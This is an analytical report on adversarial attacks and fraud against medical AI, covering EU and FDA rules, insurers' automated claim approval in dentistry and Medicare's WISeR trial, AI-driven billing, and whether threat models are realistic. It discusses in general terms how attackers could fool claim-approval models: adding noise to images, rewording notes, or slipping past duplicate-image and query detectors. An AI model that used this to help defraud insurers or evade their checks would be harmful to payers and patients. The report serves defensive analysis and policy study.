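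Article 15 also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's weaknesses. That phrase doesn't obviously include a clinic that uses the device. The separate passage on adversarial examples doesn't specify the attacker, so it could cover a dishonest clinic as well as an intruder. A manufacturer that reads the article as a whole might still prepare only for outsiders.

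Devices were originally due to comply by 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The *National Law Review* reported that month that systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, must now comply by 2 December 2027. AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. A device already on sale by then will mostly be exempt unless its manufacturer changes the design significantly.

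In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where Article 15 wouldn't apply directly. The Commission would instead add the Act's requirements to the device rules later. Manufacturers would then have one law to follow, but how it dealt with adversarial examples would depend on how the Commission rewrote the passage about them in Article 15.

### British and international principles

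In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator published ten joint principles for machine learning in medical devices. One calls for robust cybersecurity and for practices that ensure the "authenticity and integrity" of data. That principle would support digitally signing scans, but none of the ten mentions adversarial examples.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of regulators from many countries, published its own version of the principles in 2025. The forum's 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, builds on them and links each principle to a stage in a device's life. Such documents can help regulators use the same terms and ask for similar evidence, but each country still decides what to require.

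### Did the 2018 warning shape the rules?

The evidence that Finlayson and colleagues influenced the FDA is mainly timing and similarity. They published their warning in 2018 and 2019, and a US health agency then wrote that regulators should assess devices for resistance to attack. Six years later, the FDA asked for something similar in its draft. The radiology societies and the National Academy of Medicine had repeated the warning in between, so FDA officials could easily have come across it.

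The FDA's draft guidance cites no outside source on adversarial attacks. Its chapter on cybersecurity cites only the FDA's own guidance. Regulators often leave out references, but the draft's chapter on data does cite outside work. It supports its point about bias with a magazine article and its point about testing with papers from medical and statistics journals. The FDA says it based its recommendations on its experience of reviewing AI devices and on current "regulatory science research", a phrase that could cover almost any research.

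The vocabulary in the FDA's draft comes from general computer security. Evasion and poisoning are standard categories in NIST's taxonomy of attacks, an edition of which was published a year before the draft. The draft also includes overfitting and performance drift, which are not types of attack in NIST's scheme. The FDA seems to have combined the security researchers' categories with problems it already knew from medical AI.

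In its broader cybersecurity guidance, the FDA explains why security matters by citing the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals around the world, and a 2020 attack on a German hospital that forced patients to go elsewhere. It also mentions flaws in widely used software components. These incidents affected real hospitals and products, so they probably did more than any laboratory demonstration to persuade regulators.

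The EU's text is harder to trace because European laws don't normally cite scientific papers. The Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, mentioned adversarial examples in a passage that applied to all high-risk AI, including systems used in hiring and policing. By then, computer scientists had been publishing on adversarial examples for more than seven years, mostly using everyday photographs, so the Commission could have written the passage without any research on attacks against medical classifiers.

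A better test is to look for ideas specific to Finlayson's group. The group proposed hashing each image at capture. The FDA also suggests cryptographic hashes, but as a defence against data poisoning. The group also stressed that the attacker might be the doctor, the drug company or the insurer. The FDA's draft describes "cyber threats" and "cyber attackers" but doesn't consider that the person who submits the image may profit from a wrong answer.

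Regulators most likely took the idea of adversarial examples from the general security literature. Finlayson's work may have helped convince them that the subject belonged in medicine, but the public documents contain no direct evidence of this. Minutes or early drafts that mentioned the papers would strengthen the case for their influence.

### Insurers' software

Whether US device law covers a piece of software depends on the software's purpose. The FDA's draft covers software that meets the legal definition of a device, which broadly means that it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A program that checks whether the billing codes on a claim fit together does none of these. Since 2016, Congress has also explicitly excluded software that handles claims and billing for hospitals and clinics. An insurer therefore doesn't have to show the FDA any tests of its claims model, even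 if anyone could manipulate it.

A harder case would be an insurer that checked claims with a mole classifier the FDA had already authorised for clinics. The manufacturer would have had to consider security, but probably with intruders in mind, since the FDA defines cybersecurity largely as preventing unauthorised access and use. The main threat to the insurer would be the dermatologist who takes the photograph, which is an authorised use. The FDA does ask manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and a cautious manufacturer might include fraud. But these duties fall on the company that applies to sell the device, not on the insurer that buys it.

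The EU's AI Act can reach further because it also classifies software by use. Its high-risk list includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for health care, and systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. Article 15 will apply to these systems from December 2027, eight months before it applies to medical devices. A private insurer's program for checking whether a scan supports a claim doesn't clearly fall into either group.

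## Has anyone attacked the AI that payers use?

There seems to be no confirmed public case of anyone using invisible noise to fool a payer's software. The opportunity now exists, because several dental insurers use AI to read the X-rays that dentists send with claims, and some of this software can approve a claim without human review. The known frauds are cruder. For example, one dental provider submitted the same X-ray for almost 40 patients. Insurers also blame hospitals' AI for billions of dollars in extra bills, but most of that money probably doesn't come from fooling a model.

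### Dental insurers went first

Finlayson could find no insurers using image-reading AI for approvals in 2019, but in his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* he expected them to start once the FDA had authorised more diagnostic software. Dentistry was a natural place to start because dentists often send X-rays with their claims. Delta Dental, a large dental insurer, says insurers receive far too many claims to check each one for fraud by hand.

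In January 2023 another insurer, Anthem, announced a system of this kind for 12 states. Its announcement, *We're adding augmented intelligence to improve dental claim processing*, describes software that compares X-rays, gum measurements and the dentist's written explanation with the rules of the patient's plan. Anthem chose the word "augmented" to stress that people could still step in.

Overjet, a company that makes dental AI, goes further. It says that the dental insurers it works with cover 100 million members. A claim passes through its system roughly like this:

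1. The dentist submits the claim in the usual way. Overjet says its software can typically handle even low-quality, non-digital images.
2. The software reads the X-rays and any photographs from inside the mouth, and checks whether they meet the insurer's guidelines for the treatment. It covers more than 350 procedure codes.
3. If they do, it can approve the claim automatically, according to Dentistry33's *Overjet launches the next evolution of Insurance Intelligence Platform*.
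4. The insurer's dental consultants review claims that need a person's judgement, with the software's measurements marked on the image.

The fraud scenarios of 2018 needed the third step but lacked it. A dishonest dentist who gets an altered X-ray past the software may never have to convince a person. If the attempt fails, a consultant may look at the image and see a healthy tooth. The first step also matters because an insurer that accepts pictures of old film X-rays can't require a digital signature from the X-ray machine.

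The consultants may also rely on the software. John Campbell, dental director at the insurer Principal, says in Overjet's *Dental AI for Insurers* that AI has made Principal's consultants faster and reduced the differences between them. In slides for the National Academies, Overjet put the consistency between human reviewers at only 60%. Consultants who use AI may agree more because they have become more accurate, or because they are all following the same program. The experiments on automation bias make the second explanation plausible.

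Some insurers give software less power. Delta Dental of Michigan tested a program that only helps choose which claims its clinicians should review, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Delta Dental of Michigan Clinicians Confirm NovoHealth Dental AI Achieves Exceptional Accuracy*.

Some dentists say that insurers' software also rejects claims by itself. In Rubin and Ricci's interview, *Q&A*, the dentist Richard Ricci describes programs that measure how far the jawbone has receded from the edge of the tooth's enamel. If the distance is too short, Ricci says, the program rejects the claim for a deep cleaning and nobody looks at the X-ray. This is one dentist's allegation, but such a rule would be easy to game. The angle of the X-ray beam affects how far the bone appears to be from the enamel, so a dentist could increase the measured distance without altering the image file, much like tilting the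 camera in the *Science* article.

Dentists may also know more about these models than the average black-box attacker. Overjet sells to dental practices as well as insurers. If both versions share a model, a dentist could test several images on the practice's version and submit the one that best supports the claim.

### What WISeR's software decides

Outside dentistry, the most prominent use of AI in approvals is a Medicare trial called WISeR (the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model). CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, launched it in six states in January 2026 and plans to run it through 2031. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) explains that doctors in those states now need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private technology companies review the requests, and CMS invited them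 to use AI.

The division of labour resembles Overjet's. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a human clinician must review every refusal but not every approval, and the aim is "auto-approvals" wherever possible. Doctors can instead skip the request for advance approval and have the claim checked before payment. A clinician reviews every claim checked this way, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, so someone trying to cheat would have a better chance by requesting approval in advance.

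It is less clear whether any of the software reads images. CMS tells doctors to include "relevant lab or imaging results" where needed, which probably means the radiologist's written report in most cases. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that each company uses a proprietary algorithm, and that CMS and one of the companies, Humata, declined to explain how Humata's works. An attack on WISeR would therefore more likely involve the wording of a doctor's notes than the pixels of a scan.

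WISeR's rules would give such an attacker many chances, because doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, whereas most black-box attackers worry about running out of queries. Resubmitting wouldn't help much with adversarial noise, since recent black-box methods can need hundreds of queries. At three days per answer, 1,000 attempts in a row would take more than eight years. But a doctor could easily rewrite the notes three or four times until a request succeeded.

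The digital-rights group EFF sued CMS for its records and found that Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, hadn't finished its system a month before the launch. Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until the system was ready, so for a while nobody in Ohio needed to deceive the software.

The companies have an incentive to refuse requests. For each refusal that counts, CMS pays the company a share of the treatment's average cost in that region, adjusted for the quality of the company's work. The company gets nothing if the doctor or patient wins on appeal. According to EFF, poor quality scores reduce the payment by only 5–10%, and two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Clinicians who treat wounds told HMP Global Learning Network that some refusals cited a lack of evidence that was plainly in the records they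 had sent. These errors may be software failures, which can happen without an attack.

Doctors reacted quickly. Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared health records from 2024 to June 2026 in the six states with those in the rest of the country. *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) reports that patients in the WISeR states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments. The researchers can't yet tell whether patients needed the treatments they didn't receive.

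The gap narrowed after the first three months, perhaps because the companies worked through their backlogs or because doctors learned what to write. Only the second explanation would resemble the trial and error that Finlayson saw in billing departments, and treatment counts can't distinguish between the two. The trial may not last, because its funding depends on a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026, and a House committee has already voted to cut off the money.

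State laws also concentrate on refusals. Four states passed laws in 2025 against using AI to refuse care, and Arizona's requires a health care provider to review the case independently first, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). By April 2026 nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions, Digital Health Insights reports, and RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) describes new rules in seven states, most of them starting in January 2027. These laws usually don't cover employers that insure their own workers, as Becker's notes in *Federal vs. state AI rules*. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override many state AI laws, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), but the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive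 order alone can't do this. Protecting patients from wrongful refusals is a sensible priority, but it leaves approvals to the software, and approvals are what a dishonest clinic wants. Insurers could reduce that risk fairly cheaply by having people check a random sample of approved claims.

### Reused X-rays and fake recordings

The best examples of image fraud come from Pearl, another dental AI company, which tested its software with several national insurers. *Pearl AI Computer Vision Breakthrough*, an undated company announcement on InsuranceNewsNet, describes one provider who used the same X-ray of a toothless mouth to get expensive dentures approved for almost 40 patients, and another who submitted one patient's full set of X-rays 18 times.

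These X-rays were apparently genuine, and only the claims about them were false. The dentists had to get past the insurers' existing checks, which presumably relied on people who had no practical way to compare thousands of images. Pearl's software wasn't the target, but it detected the false claims. Pearl was advertising that software and didn't name the providers, so the cases are less certain than convictions would be. Delta Dental points out that dentists sometimes attach the wrong image by mistake, but that can hardly explain why X-rays of the same mouth were submitted for 40 patients.

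Finlayson's group predicted that fraudsters would begin by submitting another patient's image and that insurers would then start checking whose image it was. Both have now happened in dentistry. The group expected fraudsters to add adversarial noise to images next, but a dentist whose reused X-ray is caught has easier options, such as submitting a different patient's X-ray or one generated by a chatbot.

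Prosecutors have already accused people of using AI to fabricate evidence other than medical scans. In June 2025 the US Justice Department charged 324 people over schemes seeking more than $14.6 billion. *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the defendants included two executives of Pakistani marketing companies, accused of using AI to fake recordings of Medicare patients agreeing to receive products. The recordings allegedly supported about $703 million in fraudulent claims. They were most likely meant for human auditors, since their purpose was to prove that patients had consented.

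### Would anyone notice an attack with noise?

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. If the software approves an altered X-ray, a person may never open it, and anyone who did would see nothing unusual. Software that looks for repeated images wouldn't flag it either, because the X-ray is new and shows the right patient. A dentist might also aim an adversarial attack at the duplicate check instead of the diagnosis, by adding noise to a reused X-ray so that the software doesn't recognise it.

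Even if investigators uncovered a fraud that used an adversarial attack, the records might not describe it as one. A prosecutor can have a second dentist examine the patient to prove that the first billed for treating healthy teeth. Nobody has to work out why the insurer's model approved the claim, and the insurer has little reason to disclose that its model failed.

The insurer could get better evidence from an audit that picks approved claims at random and compares each image with the original on the dentist's X-ray machine. No insurer seems to have published one. If one approved image in 1,000 had been altered, the chance of finding no alterations among 3,000 images would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean result would suggest a lower rate. The audit would still miss a dentist who had also replaced the original.

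### Do AI coding tools raise hospital bills?

The *Science* article also predicted that software would take over the search for profitable billing codes. Many hospitals now use programs that draft notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and others that turn notes into codes. Insurers complain that these tools raise "coding intensity", meaning that hospitals record their patients as sicker than before and charge more for them.

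The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a group of US health insurers, has published the most detailed estimate. Its analysts looked at insurance claims from spring 2022 to early 2025. *BCBS study*, from Becker's, explains that they focused on tens of thousands of maternity admissions and on one diagnosis, anaemia after heavy bleeding, which typically needs treatment, sometimes a blood transfusion. If more women were actually ill, treatment should have risen along with the diagnosis. At the hospitals where the diagnosis rose fastest, treatment rose less than the analysts expected.

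Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* puts the extra cost in maternity care at about $22 million. *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* gives far larger national estimates of $663 million for patients admitted to hospital and at least $1.67 billion for outpatients. These estimates are based on the assumption that something similar is happening across many other kinds of care. In a separate analysis, the association attributed about a fifth of a 9% rise in hospital costs per member to coding, or just under two percentage points in a single year, HealthLeaders reports. The association's latest figure, from September 2026, is $942 million over two years, according to LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*.

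The weakest part of the research is the link to AI. The analysts saw that bills rose while software companies were announcing new tools and hospitals were reporting in surveys that they used them. AI is a plausible cause, but hospitals could also have hired better human coders. A stronger study would compare hospitals that adopted the tools with similar ones that didn't. Skila AI, a news site, reports that a Trilliant Health analysis found increases of 12 to 20 percentage points in high-intensity coding at hospitals that adopted AI note-taking. But Skila AI also presents the whole $2.3 billion as a proven effect of AI, so its account of the Trilliant analysis deserves some caution.

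The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated and points instead to an ageing population and hospitals' legal duty to code correctly. Ageing can't explain much of a three-year change in maternity wards. The companies that sell the tools argue more convincingly that doctors used to leave out conditions their patients had. A provider expert similarly told the finance association HFMA (2026) that the figures reflect more accurate records.

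Better records could produce the pattern that the insurers found. Many women lose blood in childbirth, and a busy doctor might not record a mild case of anaemia that needs no transfusion. Software that reads every lab result would add the diagnosis without changing the treatment. An auditor would have to compare the new diagnoses with the women's blood tests to find out whether hospitals are correcting or exaggerating their records. Insurers could be right that they are paying more for the same care even if every code is accurate.

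### Refusals and appeals

Insurers also use AI against these bills. PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) describes providers using AI to submit prior authorisation requests and insurers using it to sort and evaluate them. UnitedHealth expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital chain HCA expects about $400 million, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*. Those savings include ordinary office efficiency, so they don't measure how much either side takes from the other.

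CommonSpirit Health, another hospital group, says that insurers' initial refusals of prior authorisation amount to $3 billion in billed charges. The Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny* adds that refusals rose by 7% in the first nine months of the group's 2026 financial year. The real loss must be smaller, because insurers rarely pay the full billed charge and reverse some refusals. CommonSpirit's figures also don't separate refusals by AI from refusals by people.

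Payers say these checks prevent waste and protect patients from pointless procedures, but critics say too many refusals are wrong. KFF Health News cites reporting that insurers used algorithms to refuse claims rapidly, apparently with little human review. A June 2026 letter from Rep. DelBene's office cites government reports on private Medicare plans in which 75% of appealed refusals were overturned, and 95% of those for care after a hospital stay. People presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate among all refusals is probably lower, though it could still be high. The figures also don't show whether a person or a program made the mistakes.

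Software that can write requests can also write appeals. In WISeR, the reviewing companies must cover the cost of every resubmission and get paid at most once per patient for a given treatment. A clinic that automatically contested every refusal might therefore make refusing unprofitable without fooling the model.

### Attack or ordinary upcoding?

An adversarial attack needs a model to deceive, and many of these practices don't have one:

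| Practice | What it is |
|---|---|
| Sending one X-ray for many patients, past human reviewers | Ordinary fraud |
| Sending it to software that decides by itself | Fraud and, broadly defined, an adversarial attack |
| Faking a patient's recorded consent for an auditor | Forgery |
| Recording a real illness that the doctor left out | Accurate coding |
| Adding a diagnosis that the patient doesn't have | Upcoding |
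| Rewording notes until a payer's model wrongly approves them | An adversarial attack, broadly defined |
| Refusing valid claims with the payer's own model | Wrongful denial |

Most of the spending that insurers blame on AI comes from accurate coding or upcoding. Insurers often pay for hospital stays using a fixed formula that takes the diagnosis codes as given. An extra diagnosis, whether or not software suggested it, can therefore raise the payment without misleading any machine-learning model.

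Some tools sold to dentists come closer to what Finlayson's group had in mind. Pearl's *Claimcheck* looks for likely problems in a claim before the dentist submits it, and flags treatments for which the practice could have charged more. It can help an honest dentist find a missing document, but a dishonest one could use it as a substitute for the insurer's checks, editing a claim until the warnings stop in order to find a version that the insurer would accept. Because Pearl also sells claim-checking software to insurers, *Claimcheck* might be a good substitute.

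## Were the threat models realistic?

The threat models were only partly realistic. The attackers in the medical scenarios have believable motives, but most of them could get what they want more easily without invisible noise. Noise makes the most sense for a clinic whose insurer requires an image, checks which patient it shows, and lets software make the decision. Criminals who attack image-reading software in other industries mostly use crude tricks. If attacks are rare, a defence against noise can cause more errors than it prevents.

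### What the attacker is free to change

In July 2018, three months after Finlayson's preprint, Gilmer and colleagues complained that researchers were defending models against attackers who didn't resemble any real ones. Besides the usual questions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, they asked whether an easier method would serve. They distinguish five degrees of freedom:

| What the attacker has to supply | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
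|---|---|
| A given image, with a change that nobody could see even beside the original | None found |
| A given image, with any change that preserves its content | A pirate crops a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
| Any input that doesn't look suspicious | Someone on a blacklist disguises their face to get past a camera while guards watch |
| Any input with a certain content | A spammer puts an advertisement in a picture to get it past a spam filter |
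| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Most research on defences assumed something close to the first row. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that fitted it and found no compelling example. A subtle change can help an attacker, who may be able to deny it or use it for longer before anyone notices. But in the cases they examined, the attacker could also succeed with a visible change or a different starting image.

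Their best-known example is the stop sign. Many papers describe an attacker who alters a sign slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. The attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

Another of their examples, cheque fraud, is closer to an insurance claim. An earlier paper had suggested altering a cheque so that a bank's software would read a larger amount than was written. A bank teller who looked at the cheque would see the true amount and reverse the payment, so an ordinary forgery might work better. The dishonest dermatologist has the same problem, because an auditor who opens the file will see a harmless mole even if noise makes the insurer's classifier report melanoma.

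### Three medical attackers

These examples come from outside medicine, but the same questions apply to the scenarios that Finlayson's group and others described. The answers below are judgements, since no one has observed these attacks.

| | Melanoma claim | Trial scan | Hospital sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Dermatologist | Drug company | Intruder or employee |
| Goal | Payment for removing a harmless mole | Smaller measured tumours in treated patients | A wrong diagnosis for one patient |
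| Knowledge of the model | Little, unless similar software is on sale | Possibly a lot, if the regulator names the software | Little, though an employee may know the product |
| Starting image | Any patient the doctor chooses | Scans of the trial's patients | The victim's scan |
| Who might look | An auditor without the original | Regulators, who could ask hospitals for the originals | Usually a radiologist |
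| Change needed | One that doesn't look suspicious | One that survives a comparison with the original | A convincing forgery, or noise if software decides alone |
| Easier method | Send a picture of a real melanoma | Leave out patients who did badly | Change the written report |

The trial scan comes closest to the first row of Gilmer's list, because an inspector could compare the company's copy with the hospital's original. But the inspector could also have a computer subtract one file from the other, which would reveal a change of even a single grey level, as would a hash stored at capture. Making the change invisible would therefore protect the company only if the inspector compared the scans by eye.

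Sabotage is the least convincing use of adversarial noise. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, use Finlayson's work as an example of an attack that takes far more effort than it's worth. An intruder who can reach a patient's scan undetected, they argue, could more simply alter the medical record. This is a good objection to the hospital intruder scenario, but it doesn't apply to the dermatologist, who took the photograph and so already has access to it. Most of the *Science* article was about people with that kind of access.

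### Another patient's image, a tilted camera or a false code

Even the dermatologist has easier options than an adversarial attack. A false billing code takes seconds to enter. If the insurer requires a photograph, the dermatologist can send one of another patient's melanoma or try a more favourable camera angle. Finlayson's group answered these objections, some more convincingly than others.

The best reply is that identity checks stop people from submitting another patient's images, and dental insurers have begun to catch reused X-rays. But these checks don't stop a good forgery, which would get past both an auditor and the software.

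The reply that adversarial noise is deniable is weaker. Noise is easy to deny as long as nobody looks for it, since the image seems untouched. But if an investigator obtains the original and finds that somebody shifted 150,000 values in exactly the directions that raise a melanoma score, there is no innocent explanation. A doctor who attached the wrong file can claim it was a mistake, and one who tilted the camera hardly has to explain anything. Someone worried about prosecution would probably prefer either of those methods.

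Borderline cases are more useful to an attacker because an auditor can't easily call the claim false. But a borderline score is also easier to change, and a second photograph in different light might be enough to change it.

In his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson conceded that image attacks weren't "that realistic today." That is partly out of date, since dental insurers now use image-reading software for approvals. But the threat is realistic only if doctors would also prefer adversarial images to outright fakes, and image generators have made fakes much easier to produce.

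### Can the attacker get the model and the file?

To use PGD, an attacker needs the digital image and either the target model or a good imitation of it. Defenders of the medical scenarios reply that hospitals take images in standard ways, that developers build on the same few networks, and that many potential attackers are insiders.

Standard imaging and shared networks help the attacker, and Raff and colleagues agree about the networks. But they cite research in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with complete knowledge. This is consistent with the transfer results on medical images.

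The argument about insiders is harder to judge because someone with access to the file may not have access to the model. The dermatologist, for example, has the file but not the insurer's model. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examine a hospital attack, published by other researchers, in which the attacker was assumed to have both. A nurse or doctor wants to read a patient's record without authorization, and the hospital uses a model to flag unusual access to records. The attacker makes additional requests designed to make the forbidden one look normal.

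Eykholt and colleagues object that a nurse wouldn't have access to the security model. Someone in the IT department might, but that person could bypass the model. The attacker also needs to know what everyone else has been looking at. The hospital logs about 82,500 requests a week, and even the partial-knowledge attack requires the attacker to observe about 24,700 of them. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140 requests. That's probably too low, since doctors open a record more than once and see some of what their colleagues do, but even ten times as many would be far too few.

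Many insider attacks on medical images are less realistic for the same reason. An insurance employee who can copy the model's weights may also be able to approve the claim without altering an image. The exception is someone who can get a similar model legally, as dentists perhaps can from companies that also supply insurers.

An attacker without a substitute model has to experiment on the real system, where the defender may notice. Eykholt and colleagues tested this with small everyday photographs. The Square attack, which needs a model's answers but not its weights, took an average of 63 queries to fool an ordinary model. Most of those queries were almost identical, so a simple detector that compared each image with the previous 50 could spot them. On a model with adversarial training, one such detector caught the attacker in 87 of 100 attempts. It also raised no false alarms on more than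 117,000 photographs of landmarks.

There are two reasons not to rely on this detector in medicine. Attackers who sent 35 harmless images between attempts succeeded somewhat more often, and Eykholt and colleagues report that with longer gaps they almost always succeeded. Medical images also resemble each other more than holiday photographs do. Two X-rays of the same patient taken days apart may be nearly identical, so the detector might raise many more false alarms in a hospital. An insurer is probably better protected by the fact that every query is a claim with a doctor's name on it.

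### What criminals do to image classifiers

Criminals already have a reason to fool image-recognition software, for example when they copy a bank's website to steal passwords. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for adversarial examples among such pages. A security company gave them records from a commercial phishing detector that uses several image classifiers to recognise logos and login forms.

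In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, which meant that a person had to check them. Two of the researchers went through about half of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial. They then worked out how each one had confused the detector. Some pages used more than one trick:

| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
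| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |

Some criminals misspelled "password". None of these tricks requires calculus or access to the detector's weights, and Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the tricks probably didn't come from a gradient method. They can't be certain, because they can't tell from a finished image how somebody made it.

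A more serious limitation is that their sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. A successful PGD attack can make a model extremely confident in the wrong answer, as it did with Finlayson's classifiers, so a page altered this way would have passed as safe and never reached the researchers. The study therefore shows that crude tricks are common, but it is much weaker evidence on whether anyone also uses sophisticated ones.

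Other evidence supports this. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Eykholt and colleagues describe a real fraud from China in which two people defeated a face recognition system to issue fake tax invoices. The pair took high-resolution photographs of other people, animated them with a deepfake app and fed the result to the software through a modified phone that bypassed the camera. The medical equivalent would be forging a scan rather than adding invisible noise to a real one.

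Real systems also have more than one layer of defence. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook fights spam by checking first for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity. The models that examine the content of a post come last, and spammers usually can't tell which layer stopped them. An insurer could layer its checks in a similar way. The Florida dermatologist who performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures might have fooled a mole classifier every time and still been flagged for the number of claims.

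Researchers have paid much less attention to systems that contain machine learning models than to the models on their own. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks or defences in machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20% of the papers included experiments on real systems, and 27% didn't mention costs. Many papers that do consider costs measure them by counting the attacker's queries, which can be misleading. In a contest to disguise phishing pages, the winning team of two needed only 320 queries but didn't finish until the last of the 42 days, while a person working alone used 608 queries and finished in 12 days.

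Eykholt and colleagues think that generous assumptions about what attackers can do have harmed research on defences. Reviewers expect a new defence to withstand an attacker who knows everything about the model and can query it without limit, and they reject defences that only make an attack slower or easier to notice. Eykholt's group counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and only four on defences at two major security conferences in 2023. Their complaint is reasonable for a hospital deciding what to buy. But the reviewers had good reason to be suspicious, because many published defences, including the detectors for altered medical images, failed as soon as somebody attacked them properly.

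### What radiologists are told to protect first

Hospitals have more urgent security problems than adversarial attacks on AI. The American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine published their security advice in a white paper, *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025). Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity* lists its main points. The first three are layers of protection for data and equipment, practice in keeping a department running during an attack, and staff training. The fourth covers AI and cloud storage, and includes "monitoring for adversarial threats" as one of several suggestions.

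The order matches what the contributors told the meeting, though it isn't a formal ranking. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), they called people the weakest part of a hospital's defences and described AI as an additional threat. The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks on US health care organisations in 2025, more than in any other critical sector. The college's *Welcome to the Cybersecurity Resource Hub* starts with phishing and passwords.

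Po-Hao Chen, the white paper's lead author, said at the meeting that there were no published data on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically. He also said that these attacks had increased exponentially since 2000, which is hard to know without data. Nor can anyone compare how often scans are altered with how often passwords are stolen.

These priorities are sensible for keeping outsiders away from scans, but they have little bearing on fraud by the clinic itself.

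### When does a defence pay for itself?

Even a realistic threat may not justify a defence that makes the model worse for everyone else. Suppose a classifier gets 91% of ordinary images right and 0% of attacked ones. A defence such as adversarial training lowers the first figure to 87% and raises the second to 45%. (The 91% and the 0% match Finlayson's eye model, but the other two figures are invented.) If *p* is the share of images that are attacks, the defence loses 4 percentage points on the ordinary images and gains 45 on the attacked ones. It breaks even when

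0.04 × (1 − *p*) = 0.45 × *p*

*p* = 0.04 / 0.49 ≈ 8.2%.

For 10,000 images, the numbers look like this:

| Attacked images | Right answers without the defence | Right answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,100 | 8,700 |
| 100 | 9,009 | 8,658 |
| 820 | 8,354 | 8,356 |
| 2,000 | 7,280 | 7,860 |

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison using measured results. A model with one type of adversarial training was better than an undefended model if more than 7.1% of its inputs were attacks, and worse if fewer were. A third model was more accurate than the defended model on ordinary images and than the undefended model under attack, but it was never the best of the three at any attack rate.

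The break-even point depends heavily on how good the defence is. Raff and colleagues use almost the same formula but assume that a defended model does as well on attacked images as on ordinary ones. With the invented 4-point loss, that assumption would lower the break-even point from 8.2% to 4.4%. Adversarial training reduced the performance of Ghaffari Laleh's kidney cancer model so little that its break-even point would be only about 1%, if one treats AUROC like accuracy. However, the attacks in that test were very weak.

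An attack rate of 8% among the images given to a medical AI is hard to believe. Even the FBI's high estimate put fraud of every kind at 10% of health spending, and most of it involved no images. At an eye screening clinic, where the patient and the doctor both want the right answer, the share of attacks is probably close to zero. The defence would then just add 400 wrong answers for every 10,000 patients. The share might reach 8% if an insurer used the defended model only for clinics whose billing already looked suspicious.

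This treats every error as equally bad. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the gain counts ten times as much and the break-even point falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 4.5), or about 0.9%. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan. A bank can often recover money it lent by mistake, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad.

In medicine, an ordinary mistake may do more harm than a successful attack. A dermatologist who fools an insurer gets paid for an unnecessary mole removal, but a patient may die if a classifier misses a real melanoma. If the ordinary mistake is ten times as bad, the defence is worth using only when more than 47% of images are attacks. An insurer could reasonably use this ratio, while a hospital worried about sabotage could use the first one, even for the same model.

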